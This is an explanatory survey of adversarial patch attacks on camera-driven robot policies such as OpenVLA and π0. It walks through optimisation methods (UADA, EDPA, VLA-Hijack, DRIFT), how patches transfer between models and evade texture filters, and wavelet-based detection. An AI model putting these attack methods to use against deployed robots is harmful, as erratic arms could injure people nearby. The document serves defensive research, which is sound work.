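# Adversarial patches on robot cameras: what high-frequency and texture filters catch, what they miss, and how a robot should respond

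## What an adversarial patch is and how a robot's camera feeds its actions

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image, usually a printed square somewhere in the scene, that an attacker has optimised to make a vision model fail while the patch is in view. It can make an image classifier give the wrong label or make a robot that steers by camera move the wrong way. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested patches on a real industrial arm, a UR10e with a gripper and one fixed webcam. They gave it instructions such as "put the carrot on the plate", kept only the tasks it could complete, and then brought a patch into the scene. The arm moved erratically and failed 43% of the time on average.

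One family of defences screens each camera image before the robot acts on it. A texture filter is any detector that flags image regions by local appearance: fine detail, sharp gradients, poor compressibility or a learned pattern. How well it protects the robot depends on what traces the optimisation process leaves in the patch and how often the filter raises false alarms.

### The pasting formula

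Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the attack in one line, which in slightly different letters reads:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the clean image, δ is the patch, m is a mask that is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If a pixel has brightness 0.3 in the scene and 0.9 in the patch, it becomes 0 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 where m is 1 and stays at 0.3 where m is 0. The patch can differ from the scene by any amount, and only its area is limited. Wang and colleagues mostly used patches covering 5% of a 224 × 224 image, a square about 50 pixels wide.

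To find δ, the attacker pastes a first version into a recorded image, runs the model, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and adjusts the patch's colours to increase that error. Each round uses a new image and a new position, angle or size for the patch, because a patch trained on one image might work only on that image. The attacker maximises the average error over all these variations, a method called expectation over transformation. Patterns that depend on one background or camera angle produce a low average error, so the method favours a patch that can be printed once and work in many scenes.

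The formula lays the patch flat over everything else in the picture, which a real printed patch cannot do. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) simulated a physical patch, a 25 cm square lying under one of the objects the robot must handle. They projected it in perspective into the views of two cameras, one watching the scene and one on the robot's wrist. Wherever an object stood in front of the patch, they kept the object's pixels. The patch stays in place throughout the attempt, but its size and outline in the images change as the arm moves.

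Adversarial patches are older than robot models of this kind. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and a standard classifier labelled it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed their printed sticker next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Most earlier attacks had changed every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice, and most defences were built for that case. Brown and colleagues allowed the change to be visible. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which fooled the classifiers far less often, so the sticker worked mainly because its pattern had been optimised to fool them.

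They suggested that the patch works because it is more salient than any real object. A classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to pick out the most salient one. They expected a model that labels each part of an image separately to mislabel only the patch's own region. A robot model is like the classifier in that it must turn the whole picture into one movement.

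### From pixels to movement

A robot's policy is the rule that turns its observations into its next action. In a vision-language-action (VLA) model, the policy is a single neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. OpenVLA (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), an openly released model, is a good example of this design and a frequent target in patch trials.

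The camera image, scaled to 224 × 224 pixels, goes into two visual encoders. According to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), each encoder produces 256 embeddings, lists of numbers that each describe one tile in a 16 × 16 grid. Each tile is 14 pixels wide. (The literature also calls these tiles "patches", but they are unrelated to adversarial patches.) A small network called the projector then converts the embeddings into visual tokens, which have the same format as the language model's word inputs. The language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, receives the visual tokens together with the instruction and predicts seven more tokens. Each represents one number, with three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. Each number has 256 possible values. The whole process runs about six times a second on one consumer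 graphics card.

Wang and colleagues point out that neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007 in the model's units, so an attack that pushes a value into the next bin has almost no effect. The patch has to move the output much further while covering an area equal to about 13 of the image's 256 tiles. This is possible because the language model computes each action token from all the visual tokens at once, using a mechanism called attention to give some more weight than others, and a patch can draw much of that weight to itself.

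Newer models differ mainly in how they output actions. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), most combine a vision-language model of 2 to 4 billion parameters with a separate action head, which often produces continuous values instead of bins. FastWAM, which Liu and colleagues used to optimise their 25 cm square patch, predicts 32 consecutive actions from one pair of images. It also uses proprioception, the robot's measurement of its joint positions, which a print on the table cannot alter. These differences matter little for a texture filter, because it works on the image before the encoder receives it.

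### Why one wrong movement leads to the next

A robot runs in a closed loop, in which its actions change what the camera captures next. This usually helps, because if the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left, the next image shows the drift and the policy can correct it. But the next image also contains the patch. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes that OpenVLA receives a single image per step and no history, so it cannot compare the current frame with one from before the patch came into view. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked an attacked policy's attention through whole attempts and found that it repeatedly returned to the patch. The arm also drifts into positions that its training demonstrations rarely covered, where the policy may choose a poor action even from a clean image. Wang and colleagues saw simulated arms move completely out of the camera's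 field of view.

An attacker can make an effective patch without knowing how the rest of the robot's attempt will unfold. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) computed a patch from a short opening stretch of an attempt and left it unchanged in every later frame. Task success still fell significantly, both in simulation and on real robots.

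Most of the trials take place in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built for a different purpose, the study of robots that learn one task after another. Patch trials use four of its suites, with ten tasks in each:

- Spatial: put the right one of two identical bowls on a plate, going by where it stands.
- Object: pick up and place a different object in each task.
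- Goal: the same objects in the same layout, with a different goal each time.
- Long: longer tasks with varied objects.

The simulator automatically checks each attempt against conditions such as whether the bowl is on the plate. The task success rate is the share of attempts that pass.

The score without a patch matters when interpreting these trials. In the tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, the OpenVLA versions failed 11.6% of Object tasks and 46.3% of Long tasks with no patch present. Policies from 2026 score much higher without a patch. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0% success over 2,000 attempts and calls the LIBERO benchmark nearly saturated. The same model scored 82.5% on LIBERO-Plus, which alters lighting, camera positions and layouts, and 70.2% when the camera viewpoint changed. A policy with a near-perfect LIBERO score can therefore still be quite fragile even without an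 attacker.

An attack can also look more effective than it is if the patch covers the bowl, which would spoil the task without any optimisation. Many trials therefore fix the patch where it hides nothing important. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* found that even random patterns raise the failure rate somewhat, so an optimised patch should be compared with a random one of the same size. The samples are also small. A common set-up is ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and with 100 attempts a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

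### What the attacker may touch and know

In the usual threat model the attacker can change the scene and nothing else. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) states it explicitly: the attacker may place one patch in the robot's field of view, but cannot modify the model, its training data, the robot's state or the instruction. (Someone who can reach the training data has another option, the backdoor trigger, a pattern or object to which the model has secretly learned to react.)

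The attacker's knowledge varies more. With white-box access, the attacker has all the model's parameters and can compute exactly how each patch pixel affects the output. This is a realistic assumption for a robot that runs a published model unchanged. The attack by Xu and colleagues requires only the encoders' parameters. These are easier to get because many VLA models start from public encoders, but Kim and colleagues found that they had to train the visual encoder further to get good robot control, after which it no longer quite matches the public one.

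A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals. *Hidden in Plain Sight* covers an attacker who can submit images and instructions to the robot's model and observe the actions it returns. An attacker can also optimise the patch on a surrogate, a similar model they do have access to, and rely on the patch working on the robot's model too. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined why a patch might transfer between models. They compared the visual features of two VLA models on the same images and found that a linear map from one set to the other explained about 65% of the variation. A patch that distorts the first model's features will therefore tend to distort the second's.

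A fixed patch is made without regard to the filter it is tested against. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the filter and optimises the patch to get past it while still fooling the robot. A "white-box" trial can give the attacker every parameter of the robot's policy and still use a fixed patch, so readers can infer little from the label alone about how hard the test was for the filter.

### Spatial frequency

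Many texture filters detect fine detail, which has a high spatial frequency. Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness changes across an image. Here are two grids of 16 pixels, where 40 is dark and 200 is bright.

```
Low frequency             High frequency

 40   40  200  200         40  200   40  200
 40   40  200  200        200   40  200   40
 40   40  200  200         40  200   40  200
 40   40  200  200        200   40  200   40
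```

Both grids contain eight dark and eight bright pixels, so they have the same average brightness. They also have the same local entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values in a small window are, if it is computed only by counting values. But the pixels are arranged differently. Of the 24 pairs of adjacent pixels in each grid, 4 differ in brightness in the left grid and all 24 do in the right grid.

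Averaging each block of four pixels into one shrinks both grids. The left grid keeps its dark and bright halves, but the right grid loses its pattern and becomes a uniform 120. The same thing happens when a camera moves away from a print or when software scales an image down. The 25 cm square in *One Patch, Many Policies* consists of 50 by 50 coloured cells, each 5 mm wide. Up close, a cell may cover several pixels; from far enough away, several cells share one pixel and blend. Frequency in this sense is a property of the image, not the print, so the same sheet of paper can look busy in the wrist camera's image and smooth in the image from a camera across the room.

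### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector typically gives each image a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose that four clean images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and four attacked images score 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The detection rate is the share of attacked images that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Both depend on the threshold:

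| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |

A detection rate without its false alarm rate is therefore worth very little, since a detector that flags everything catches every attack.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the attacked image scores higher in 13 of the 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, a detector can have a high value and still perform badly at the low false alarm rates that a working robot needs.

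The acceptable false alarm rate depends on how many images the robot processes per attempt. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) lists limits of 220 to 520 steps per attempt for the LIBERO-Plus suites. At one image per step, a 1% false alarm rate would average three false alarms in a 300-step attempt. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, 95% of such attempts with no patch present would contain at least one. Consecutive frames look alike, so the alarms would cluster and affect fewer attempts, but a filter that halts the arm at every alarm could still interrupt a large share of ordinary work.

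## Attack trials: how patches make robot policies fail

In all these trials, the attacker makes the patch by repeatedly pasting it in, measuring its effect and adjusting it. The attacks differ in what they measure. The obvious choice is the robot's action, which the attacker tries to push as far as possible from the correct one. Other attacks measure the visual features the encoder passes on, the weight the language model gives the patch, or the features that mark out the robot's own arm. What the attacker measures determines how much of the model they need access to, and it affects how well the patch works on a model they have never had access to.

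### Attacks on the action

Wang and colleagues designed three attacks on OpenVLA's output. All three need white-box access to the whole model.

The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) tries to make the action as wrong as the robot's range allows. Its yardstick is the normalised action discrepancy (NAD), which averages over the n numbers under attack:

NAD = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − aᵢ*| / dᵢ

Here aᵢ* is the correct value, aᵢ is the model's output, and dᵢ is the distance from the correct value to the farther end of the range. Suppose the range is −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.2. The farther end is −1, so dᵢ is 1.2, and an output of −0.1 has a discrepancy of 0.3/1.2, or 25%.

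The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) targets only the three numbers that move the gripper through space. It optimises the patch to turn the movement away from the correct direction and make it end far from the correct point. In the Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA), the attacker picks a value for one or more of the model's output numbers and optimises the patch until the model outputs that value.

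Wang and colleagues made patches on the OpenVLA version trained for LIBERO's Long suite and tried them on all four suites, each of which has its own version of the model. Every attempt failed with a UADA patch, and between 83.4% and 100% failed with UPA patches. In the main TMA trials, the target value was zero, which should stop the arm from moving along or turning around the chosen axis. The outputs landed within 0.05 of the target, or about seven bins at most. The average failure rate across the suites was between 73.4% and 97.8%, depending on which output the patch targeted, compared with 23.5% without a patch.

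UADA's perfect score is weak evidence that it is the best attack, because a plain attack also made every attempt fail. Wang and colleagues adapted that attack from work on image classifiers, and it only pushes the model away from the correct answer. They then made a second batch of patches from recordings of real robots, using the general OpenVLA model, and tested these in the simulator. The plain attack did best, with an average failure rate of 71%, against 61% for UPA and 57% for the better of two UADA variants. Yet UADA produced the largest action errors, with an NAD of 31.9% against 26.7% for the plain attack. Bigger errors at each step apparently don't lead to more failed tasks, possibly because a smaller error that is always in the same direction can spoil a grasp just as well.

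(The paper labels this second batch "physical". The word refers to the recordings, and no real robot took part in those tests.)

Some of the finished patches looked like the joints of a robot arm, although the optimisation objective did not include this resemblance. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had been trained on images of one robot from too few camera angles and had become biased towards its appearance. Later attacks build on this observation.

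### Attacks on visual features

An attack that targets a model's actions has to fit the way that model encodes them. Xu and colleagues avoid this with the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), which needs only the encoders' parameters. EDPA optimises the patch both to move the embeddings of the image tiles away from their values in the clean image and to change how well those tiles match the words of the instruction. Neither objective involves an action, so the attacker doesn't need to know what kind of robot the model controls.

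The patch made OpenVLA fail every attempt in all four suites, with 500 attempts per suite and three repetitions. Two models with a second camera on the wrist failed less often. OpenVLA-OFT, a successor to OpenVLA, failed 3% of attempts on average without a patch and 65% with one. The failure rate of π0, an openly released model that outputs continuous actions, rose from 15% to 46%.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a second viewpoint may help, and that π0 benefits from being trained on wrist images from the start, which would make its encoder less dependent on how a robot arm looks from outside. Both ideas are plausible, but the three models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show whether either is right. The test was also unrealistic in that each camera got its own patch, because Xu and colleagues couldn't compute in real time how a single object would look to both cameras.

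They also tried to repair the weakness by retraining OpenVLA's visual encoder. The retraining minimises

½ ‖E(x) − E₀(x)‖² + ½ ‖E(x′) − E₀(x)‖²

where E₀ is the original encoder, E is the retrained one, x is a clean image and x′ is the same image with a patch. The first term keeps the embeddings of clean images where they were. The second pulls the embeddings of a patched image towards those of the clean one. Because the embeddings are meant to stay the same, the language model behind the encoder needs no retraining. The procedure restarts the patch from random noise at regular intervals, so that the encoder doesn't merely learn to ignore one pattern.

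Averaged over the four suites, OpenVLA's failure rates before and after were:

| Patch in view | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 27% |
| Random noise | 47% | 27% |
| EDPA | 100% | 66% |
| UPA | 97% | 61% |
| UADA | 97% | 78% |

Retraining the encoder completely removed the effect of random noise and barely reduced normal performance. It helped much less against optimised patches. Under EDPA, the attack that supplied the training examples, the robot still failed two attempts in three on average, with failure rates ranging from 39% in the Spatial suite to 91% in the Long suite. A robot with the retrained encoder would still need some other protection.

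### Patches for a model the attacker doesn't have

The attacks so far assume that the attacker has access to at least part of the robot's model. Lu and colleagues wanted a patch that an attacker could optimise on one surrogate model and then use on policies of unknown design. They call the method UPA-RFAS, where UPA stands for "universal patch attack" and is unrelated to the UPA above.

Their case for why this should work rests on the linear relation they found between the features of two models. If a matrix A maps the surrogate's features to the target's with only a small leftover, then a patch that shifts the surrogate's features by Δz must shift the target's by at least

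σ ‖Δz‖ − ε

where σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches any direction and ε bounds how much the leftover can change. So the attacker should make the shift in the surrogate as large as possible. The bound is only as good as σ, however. If A flattens even one direction almost completely, σ is close to zero and the formula guarantees nothing. A linear map that explains 65% of the variation leaves plenty of room for that. A shift in features is also still some way from a wrong movement.

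The method also includes steps meant to help the patch transfer. Before each update, it computes tiny, invisible changes to the image that weaken the patch's effect, then updates the patch to work despite them. This idea comes from image classification, where attacks made on slightly robust models tend to transfer better. Two other terms are specific to robot models. One draws attention from the words of the instruction to the patch, and the other makes the patch's features clash with the instruction's meaning. Lu and colleagues report that the patches transferred to other models, tasks and viewpoints, and to physical trials.

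An attacker may lack footage of the robot as well as the policy's parameters. The lack of footage seems to be no great obstacle, because Wang, Han and colleagues computed patches from the beginning of an attempt, without needing a recording of the whole task.

### Attacks on the robot's view of its own arm

The arm-like patches led Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) to a more direct approach in *VLA-Hijack*. They argue that to plan a movement, a model must find its own arm in the camera image, then find the object, then work out the path between them. If it mistakes the patch for its arm, it plans every movement from the wrong place. Since any robot model has to learn what its arm looks like, the same attack should work on models with different designs.

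Fu and colleagues' attack suppresses the features of the real arm, so that the encoder's output there no longer resembles its output for the clean image. It also pulls the patch's features towards those of a robot arm, using both the arm's appearance and words for it. When they left out the suppression, failure rates on other models dropped almost to the level without an attack.

The simplest evidence for their explanation comes from a patch that needed no optimisation, an ordinary picture of a robot arm. When they pasted it in, OpenVLA's failure rate in the Spatial suite rose to 66%, compared with 27% for random noise and 16% for no patch. The same picture had little effect on models with other designs. UniVLA, which plans in a learned space of abstract actions, failed 5% to 16% of attempts, depending on the suite.

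The optimised patch did far more. Fu and colleagues made it on one version of OpenVLA and tested it on twelve models, four each of three designs, with 500 attempts per model. Average failure rates were:

| Design | No patch | UADA patch | VLA-Hijack patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 26% | 97% | 100% |
| UniVLA | 5% | 18% | 74% |
| CronusVLA | 8% | 13% | 21% |

The main reported result is an average failure rate of 61.64% on the eleven models the attacker had no access to. Three of those models are closely related to the one used to make the patch. Without them, the average falls to 47%, still about three times UADA's rate on the same eight models. A patch made from recordings of real robots did about as well in the simulator, with a failure rate of 63.68% over all twelve models.

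CronusVLA is hard to explain with the theory. It presumably also has to locate the robot's arm, but it mostly kept working, whichever model the patch came from. It uses several camera frames at once, which might help, although a patch that stays in view appears in all of them.

A new attack's lead over an older one depends heavily on how well the researchers ran the older one. Fu and colleagues found that UADA patches made from real recordings caused 29% failures in the Spatial suite, hardly more than random noise. Wang and colleagues had reported 86% for the same attack, using the same source of recordings and the same suite. Fu and colleagues optimised for 500 rounds and Wang and colleagues for 2,000, which may explain part of the gap.

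### The same patches on OpenVLA and π0

Wang, Li and Xu (2026) give a fairer comparison, because they were testing a defence and wanted all the attacks to be strong. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, they ran the attacks on OpenVLA and π0 under one protocol, with patches made only from Spatial tasks and 100 attempts per suite. The table lists task success rates with no defence, in the order Spatial, Object, Goal, Long. UADA, UPA and TMA target OpenVLA's discrete action bins, so they don't apply directly to π0's continuous actions.

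| Patch in view | OpenVLA success (%) | π0 success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78, 73, 68, 53 | 95, 95, 93, 85 |
| UADA | 0, 0, 0, 0 | – |
| TMA | 0, 0, 0, 0 | – |
| UPA | 6, 2, 10, 1 | – |
| EDPA | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 72, 95, 94, 65 |
| UPA-RFAS | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 53, 97, 85, 70 |
| VLA-Hijack | 0, 0, 1, 7 | 12, 25, 40, 8 |

Almost any optimised patch can break OpenVLA, so results from a defence tested on OpenVLA alone may be weak evidence of how it would perform on other models.

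π0 is more interesting. EDPA and UPA-RFAS made no real difference in the Object suite, and in the Goal suite only UPA-RFAS cost it a noticeable share of its successes. It would be natural to blame poor transfer, since the patches came from Spatial tasks. But in the Spatial suite itself π0 still completed 72% of attempts under EDPA and 53% under UPA-RFAS, so these attacks are also weaker against π0 on their home ground. VLA-Hijack left it with between 8% and 40%. Whatever protects π0 from the other two evidently doesn't protect its perception of its own arm. Wang, Li and Xu found the same with an ordinary image of a second robot arm, which cut π0's success to between 25% and 61%.

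### Is π0 really robust?

π0 and its successor π0.5 produce actions by flow matching. The policy starts with random numbers in place of the next several actions and improves them in ten steps:

A ← A + (1/10) · v(A, o)

A is the current draft of the actions, o is everything the robot observes, and v is a velocity, the network's estimate of the direction in which the draft should move. The camera image affects v at every step, so a patch can disrupt the draft at each of the ten steps. Still, in an earlier benchmark, π0 was considerably harder to disturb than models like OpenVLA.

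In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) call this robustness "largely illusory". They argue that earlier attacks targeted the final action or the visual features and ignored the ten steps in between. With white-box access to the model, they optimised their own patch to change the velocity at the first step only. The patch is a small square at the bottom of the wrist camera's image, where the gripper appears.

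They report results as the share of normally solvable tasks that the patch breaks. By that measure a policy that drops from 95% success to 19% has lost 80%. Averaged over the four suites:

| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| UADA, adapted to flow matching | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| EDPA | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The patch covered about 2% of the wrist image for π0 but had to cover 8% for π0.5. EDPA patches were the larger size in both columns because the smaller size was ineffective.

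Patches optimised for several early steps were unexpectedly weaker than patches optimised for one. Those for the first three steps broke 77.5% of π0's solvable tasks, and those for the first five broke 79.7%. Tae and Lee traced this to the gradients, the directions in which each step's objective would change the patch's pixels. The gradients of the first and last steps point in partly opposite directions, so adding them cancels some of the signal. When Tae and Lee removed such conflicts with a standard method, the three-step and five-step patches again broke every solvable task. A patch optimised for only one of the last four steps did almost nothing, because the draft is nearly finished by then.

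The attacked arm failed in a similar way in the five attempts that Tae and Lee traced. The gripper closed within the first seven control steps, long before it was near anything, whereas it normally closed at around step 46. The arm then kept moving with its gripper shut, and its closest distance to the object averaged 18.6 cm. In one task, they also found that the patch region received 28% to 33% of the model's attention when it processed the word "bowl", up from 1.7% in the same region without the patch.

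Tae and Lee are right that the robustness is an illusion against an attacker who has the model's parameters, and the versions of π0 and π0.5 they attacked are public. Against other attackers, some of the robustness remains. A patch made for π0 broke only 0.4% of π0.5's solvable tasks at the small size and 8.9% at the large one, while a patch made for π0.5 broke 24.7% of π0's. Tae and Lee conclude that an effective attack of this kind needs gradient access to the deployed policy. An operator might therefore gain some protection by fine-tuning a model privately, though they tested transfer only between the two public models.

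The weak averages reported for older attacks can understate the danger, because an attacker can make several patches and keep the best one. UADA's average of 30.5% on π0.5, for example, comes from three patches with different random starts. In the Spatial suite, their mean was 35 with a standard deviation of 46 points, which is only possible if one patch made nearly every trial fail and the other two almost none.

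The measured effect of EDPA on π0 depends heavily on the set-up. π0 lost about 37% of solvable tasks in the original trials by Xu and colleagues, which put a patch in each camera's image. Tae and Lee measured a 25% loss with a patch in the wrist image alone, and the figures from Wang, Li and Xu work out at 11%. Depending on the trial, one could reasonably conclude either that π0 resists EDPA or that EDPA breaks it.

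### Trials on real arms

Very little of this evidence comes from physical robots. DRIFT, VLA-Hijack and EDPA have their results from the simulator alone.

The 43% failure rate on the UR10e arm comes from the largest physical trial with a stated number of attempts: 100 attempts at grasping, placing and manipulating objects, using a patch made with UADA and not adapted further to the room. Wang and colleagues compare this with 85.9% in simulation, their result for one suite using a patch made from real recordings. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but losing about half the effect between simulation and the physical trial is plausible, since lighting, printing and camera angle all change the patch's colours before they reach the model.

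Wang, Li and Xu found a stronger effect in a smaller trial. They ran OpenVLA on a WidowX arm with a single instruction, to pick up a yellow duck and place it in a blue bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch and in 5 of 20 with a UPA patch in the scene. With so few attempts, the true success rate under attack could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 49%. Even 49% is far below the 95% measured without a patch, so there is little doubt that the patch made the arm fail more often.

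These two trials show that a patch can disrupt a real arm running OpenVLA, the most fragile model in the comparison, but not how well a physical patch would work against π0 or the newer policies with several cameras.

### Size, placement and the limits of simulation

Wang and colleagues varied the patch from 3% to 10% of the image and found that larger patches gave the attacker more control and caused more failures. They chose 5% to balance effectiveness against stealth, and several later trials used the same size. On a real table, the attacker chooses the size of the print, but how much of the image it fills also depends on the camera. If the camera moves to twice the distance, a patch that filled 5% of the image fills only a little over 1%. EDPA failed when its patch filled 2% of the wrist image, which suggests that some attacks would stop working well before the camera reached twice the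 distance.

Patches also need a minimum contrast to work reliably. Tae and Lee started with a plain grey square and limited how far each pixel could differ from it. With a limit of 5% of the brightness range, the patch broke at most 8.2% of solvable tasks, but with a limit of 10% it broke 97%. A patch can therefore work without garish colours, so a filter that relies on them can miss it.

Most simulated trials paste the patch flat onto a fixed spot in the image, which is usually the best case for the attacker. This is less artificial for DRIFT, because the wrist camera moves with the gripper, so a sticker on the gripper would stay in nearly the same part of the image. But the sticker would also appear in the other camera's view, which Tae and Lee left unchanged. Someone would also have to touch the robot to attach it, which is harder than leaving a printed sheet on a table.

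LIBERO gives a score of zero both to an arm that freezes above the bowl and to one that sweeps across the table, although only the sweeping arm is likely to hurt someone. Wang and colleagues warn of the danger to people nearby, but a failure rate doesn't measure how often an attack would injure someone.

Researchers staged all of these trials, including the ones on real robot arms. The trials show that such attacks are possible, but finding out whether anyone has used a patch against a robot in service would require incident records from the companies that operate robots.

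## Measurements of patches: why many carry fine detail and some do not

A texture filter can work only if patches differ locally from what a camera normally records. In *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022) built a defence on the observation that ordinary patches tend to contain high-frequency detail throughout, and tested it on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. One of their rules slid an 8 × 8 pixel window across each image, added up the strength of the finest detail, and blacked out large, roughly rectangular areas where the total was high. On average it changed 6,678 patch pixels per attacked image, but only 46 pixels per image of ordinary scenery. Because the rule acts only on areas of at least 3,000 pixels, it could have wrongly blacked out an area in at most about 1.5% of images.

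That gap is wide, but the test was easy. Feng and colleagues chose the thresholds to separate patches from this kind of scenery, and they used a depth map to exclude the outlines of objects. Simulated surfaces also tend to be smoother than real ones. The pixel counts show that the patches exceeded a threshold for fine detail, but they don't measure how much coarse detail the patches also contained.

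### The Haar wavelet, worked by hand

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, measured patches at several scales using the Haar wavelet transform, which splits an image into bands of detail from the finest to the coarsest. Unlike the Fourier transform, which gives the frequencies of the image as a whole, a wavelet transform also records where each kind of detail occurs, which matters when the patch fills only a small part of the image.

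The calculation takes the pixels in blocks of four, with a and b in the top row and c and d below them:

- horizontal detail = (b + d − a − c) / 2
- vertical detail = (c + d − a − b) / 2
- diagonal detail = (a + d − b − c) / 2
- approximation = (a + b + c + d) / 2

The three kinds of detail make up the finest band, D1. The approximation is twice the block's average brightness. The approximations from all the blocks form a new image, half as wide and half as high. The same calculation on that image gives the next band, D2, and repeating it gives D3, D4 and so on.

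In a checkerboard of one-pixel squares, where black is 0 and white is 1, every block has a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 0. The horizontal and vertical details are zero, and the diagonal detail is (0 + 0 − 1 − 1)/2 = −1, with size 1. The approximation is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/2 = 1 in every block, so the smaller image is uniform and all the coarser bands are zero.

If the squares are two pixels wide and line up with the blocks, every block is all black or all white, and D1 is zero. The approximations are 0 and 2, and they also form a checkerboard. Its diagonal detail is (0 + 0 − 2 − 2)/2 = −2, which has a size of 2.

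| Checkerboard | Detail in D1 | Detail in D2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel squares | 1 | 0 |
| Two-pixel squares, lined up with the blocks | 0 | 2 |
| Two-pixel squares, shifted sideways by one pixel | 1 | 0 |

Values double from one band to the next because the approximation is twice the average, so the 2 in the table doesn't mean that the pattern has more contrast. To make the bands comparable, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the values in band i by 10/2ⁱ, which turns both the 1 and the 2 into 5.

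The last row shows a weakness of the method. After the shift, an edge runs through the middle of every block, so all the detail appears in D1 even though the pattern is the same. Real patterns are irregular and their detail usually spreads over several bands, so a one-pixel shift changes their measurements less.

### Five patches, five textures and sixteen crops

Zhang and colleagues made five patches, each from a different random seed, that hide a person from Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector. They also made five adversarial textures, which are repeating patterns meant to cover a whole garment, and cropped them to patch size. For comparison, they took 16 random crops from Inria Person, a collection of photographs of people. They averaged the magnitude of the details in each band, from D1, which compares adjacent pixels, to D6, which compares adjacent blocks 32 pixels wide.

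The patches and textures had clearly higher amplitudes than the ordinary crops in bands D1 to D5. In D6, the patches and crops had about the same amplitude. Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurement with patches made against an adversarially trained detector, meaning one trained on attacked images to make it more robust. Those patches had higher amplitudes than the crops in all six bands.

These results support a modified version of the filters' premise. The patches had more detail at almost every scale, including differences between blocks 16 pixels wide, so "high contrast" describes them at least as well as "high frequency". A filter that checked only the finest band would miss much of this extra detail.

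The five patches are a very small sample, and all come from attacks on one type of detector. They differ only in their random seeds, so the error bars measure variation between seeds, not between attacks or target models. None of the patches targeted a robot policy. Random crops of photographs are also a lenient comparison, since many may show pavement or plain clothing. A robot at a kitchen table will often see cereal boxes and patterned tablecloths, which would be harder to tell from a patch.

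The measurements in the finest bands may also be biased. Zhang and colleagues appear to have decomposed the digital patches rather than photographs of printed ones, whereas the ordinary crops were photographed through a camera lens, which softens fine detail.

### Where the detail comes from

The attacker's optimisation treats each pixel of the patch as a separate variable. It will make one pixel brighter and its neighbour darker if that increases the model's error, and nothing in the basic objective favours smooth areas. Most photographs are smoother because neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface.

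*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) compares attacks that make faint changes to whole images, not adversarial patches. Attacks that adjusted the pixels directly produced changes with a broad spread of high-frequency content. Another attack optimised the input to an image-generating network, which then produced the altered image. That attack also transferred well between models, but its changes were mostly low-frequency. So at least some of the fine detail comes from how the attacker searches, and a different search method can produce less of it.

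Fine detail is also an effective way to influence a vision model. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues removed the coarse content from photographs and left only fine detail that people could barely see. Models trained and tested on these images still classified about half of them correctly. They also added noise of one frequency at a time to ordinary images and found that a normally trained model was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An attacker can therefore use fine detail, but medium-sized shapes will work too.

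Zhang and colleagues suggest a third cause, the patch's limited area. A small patch needs a strong pattern to outweigh the normal features in the rest of the image. This fits their finding that the attack produced higher amplitudes against the adversarially trained detector, which was harder to fool.

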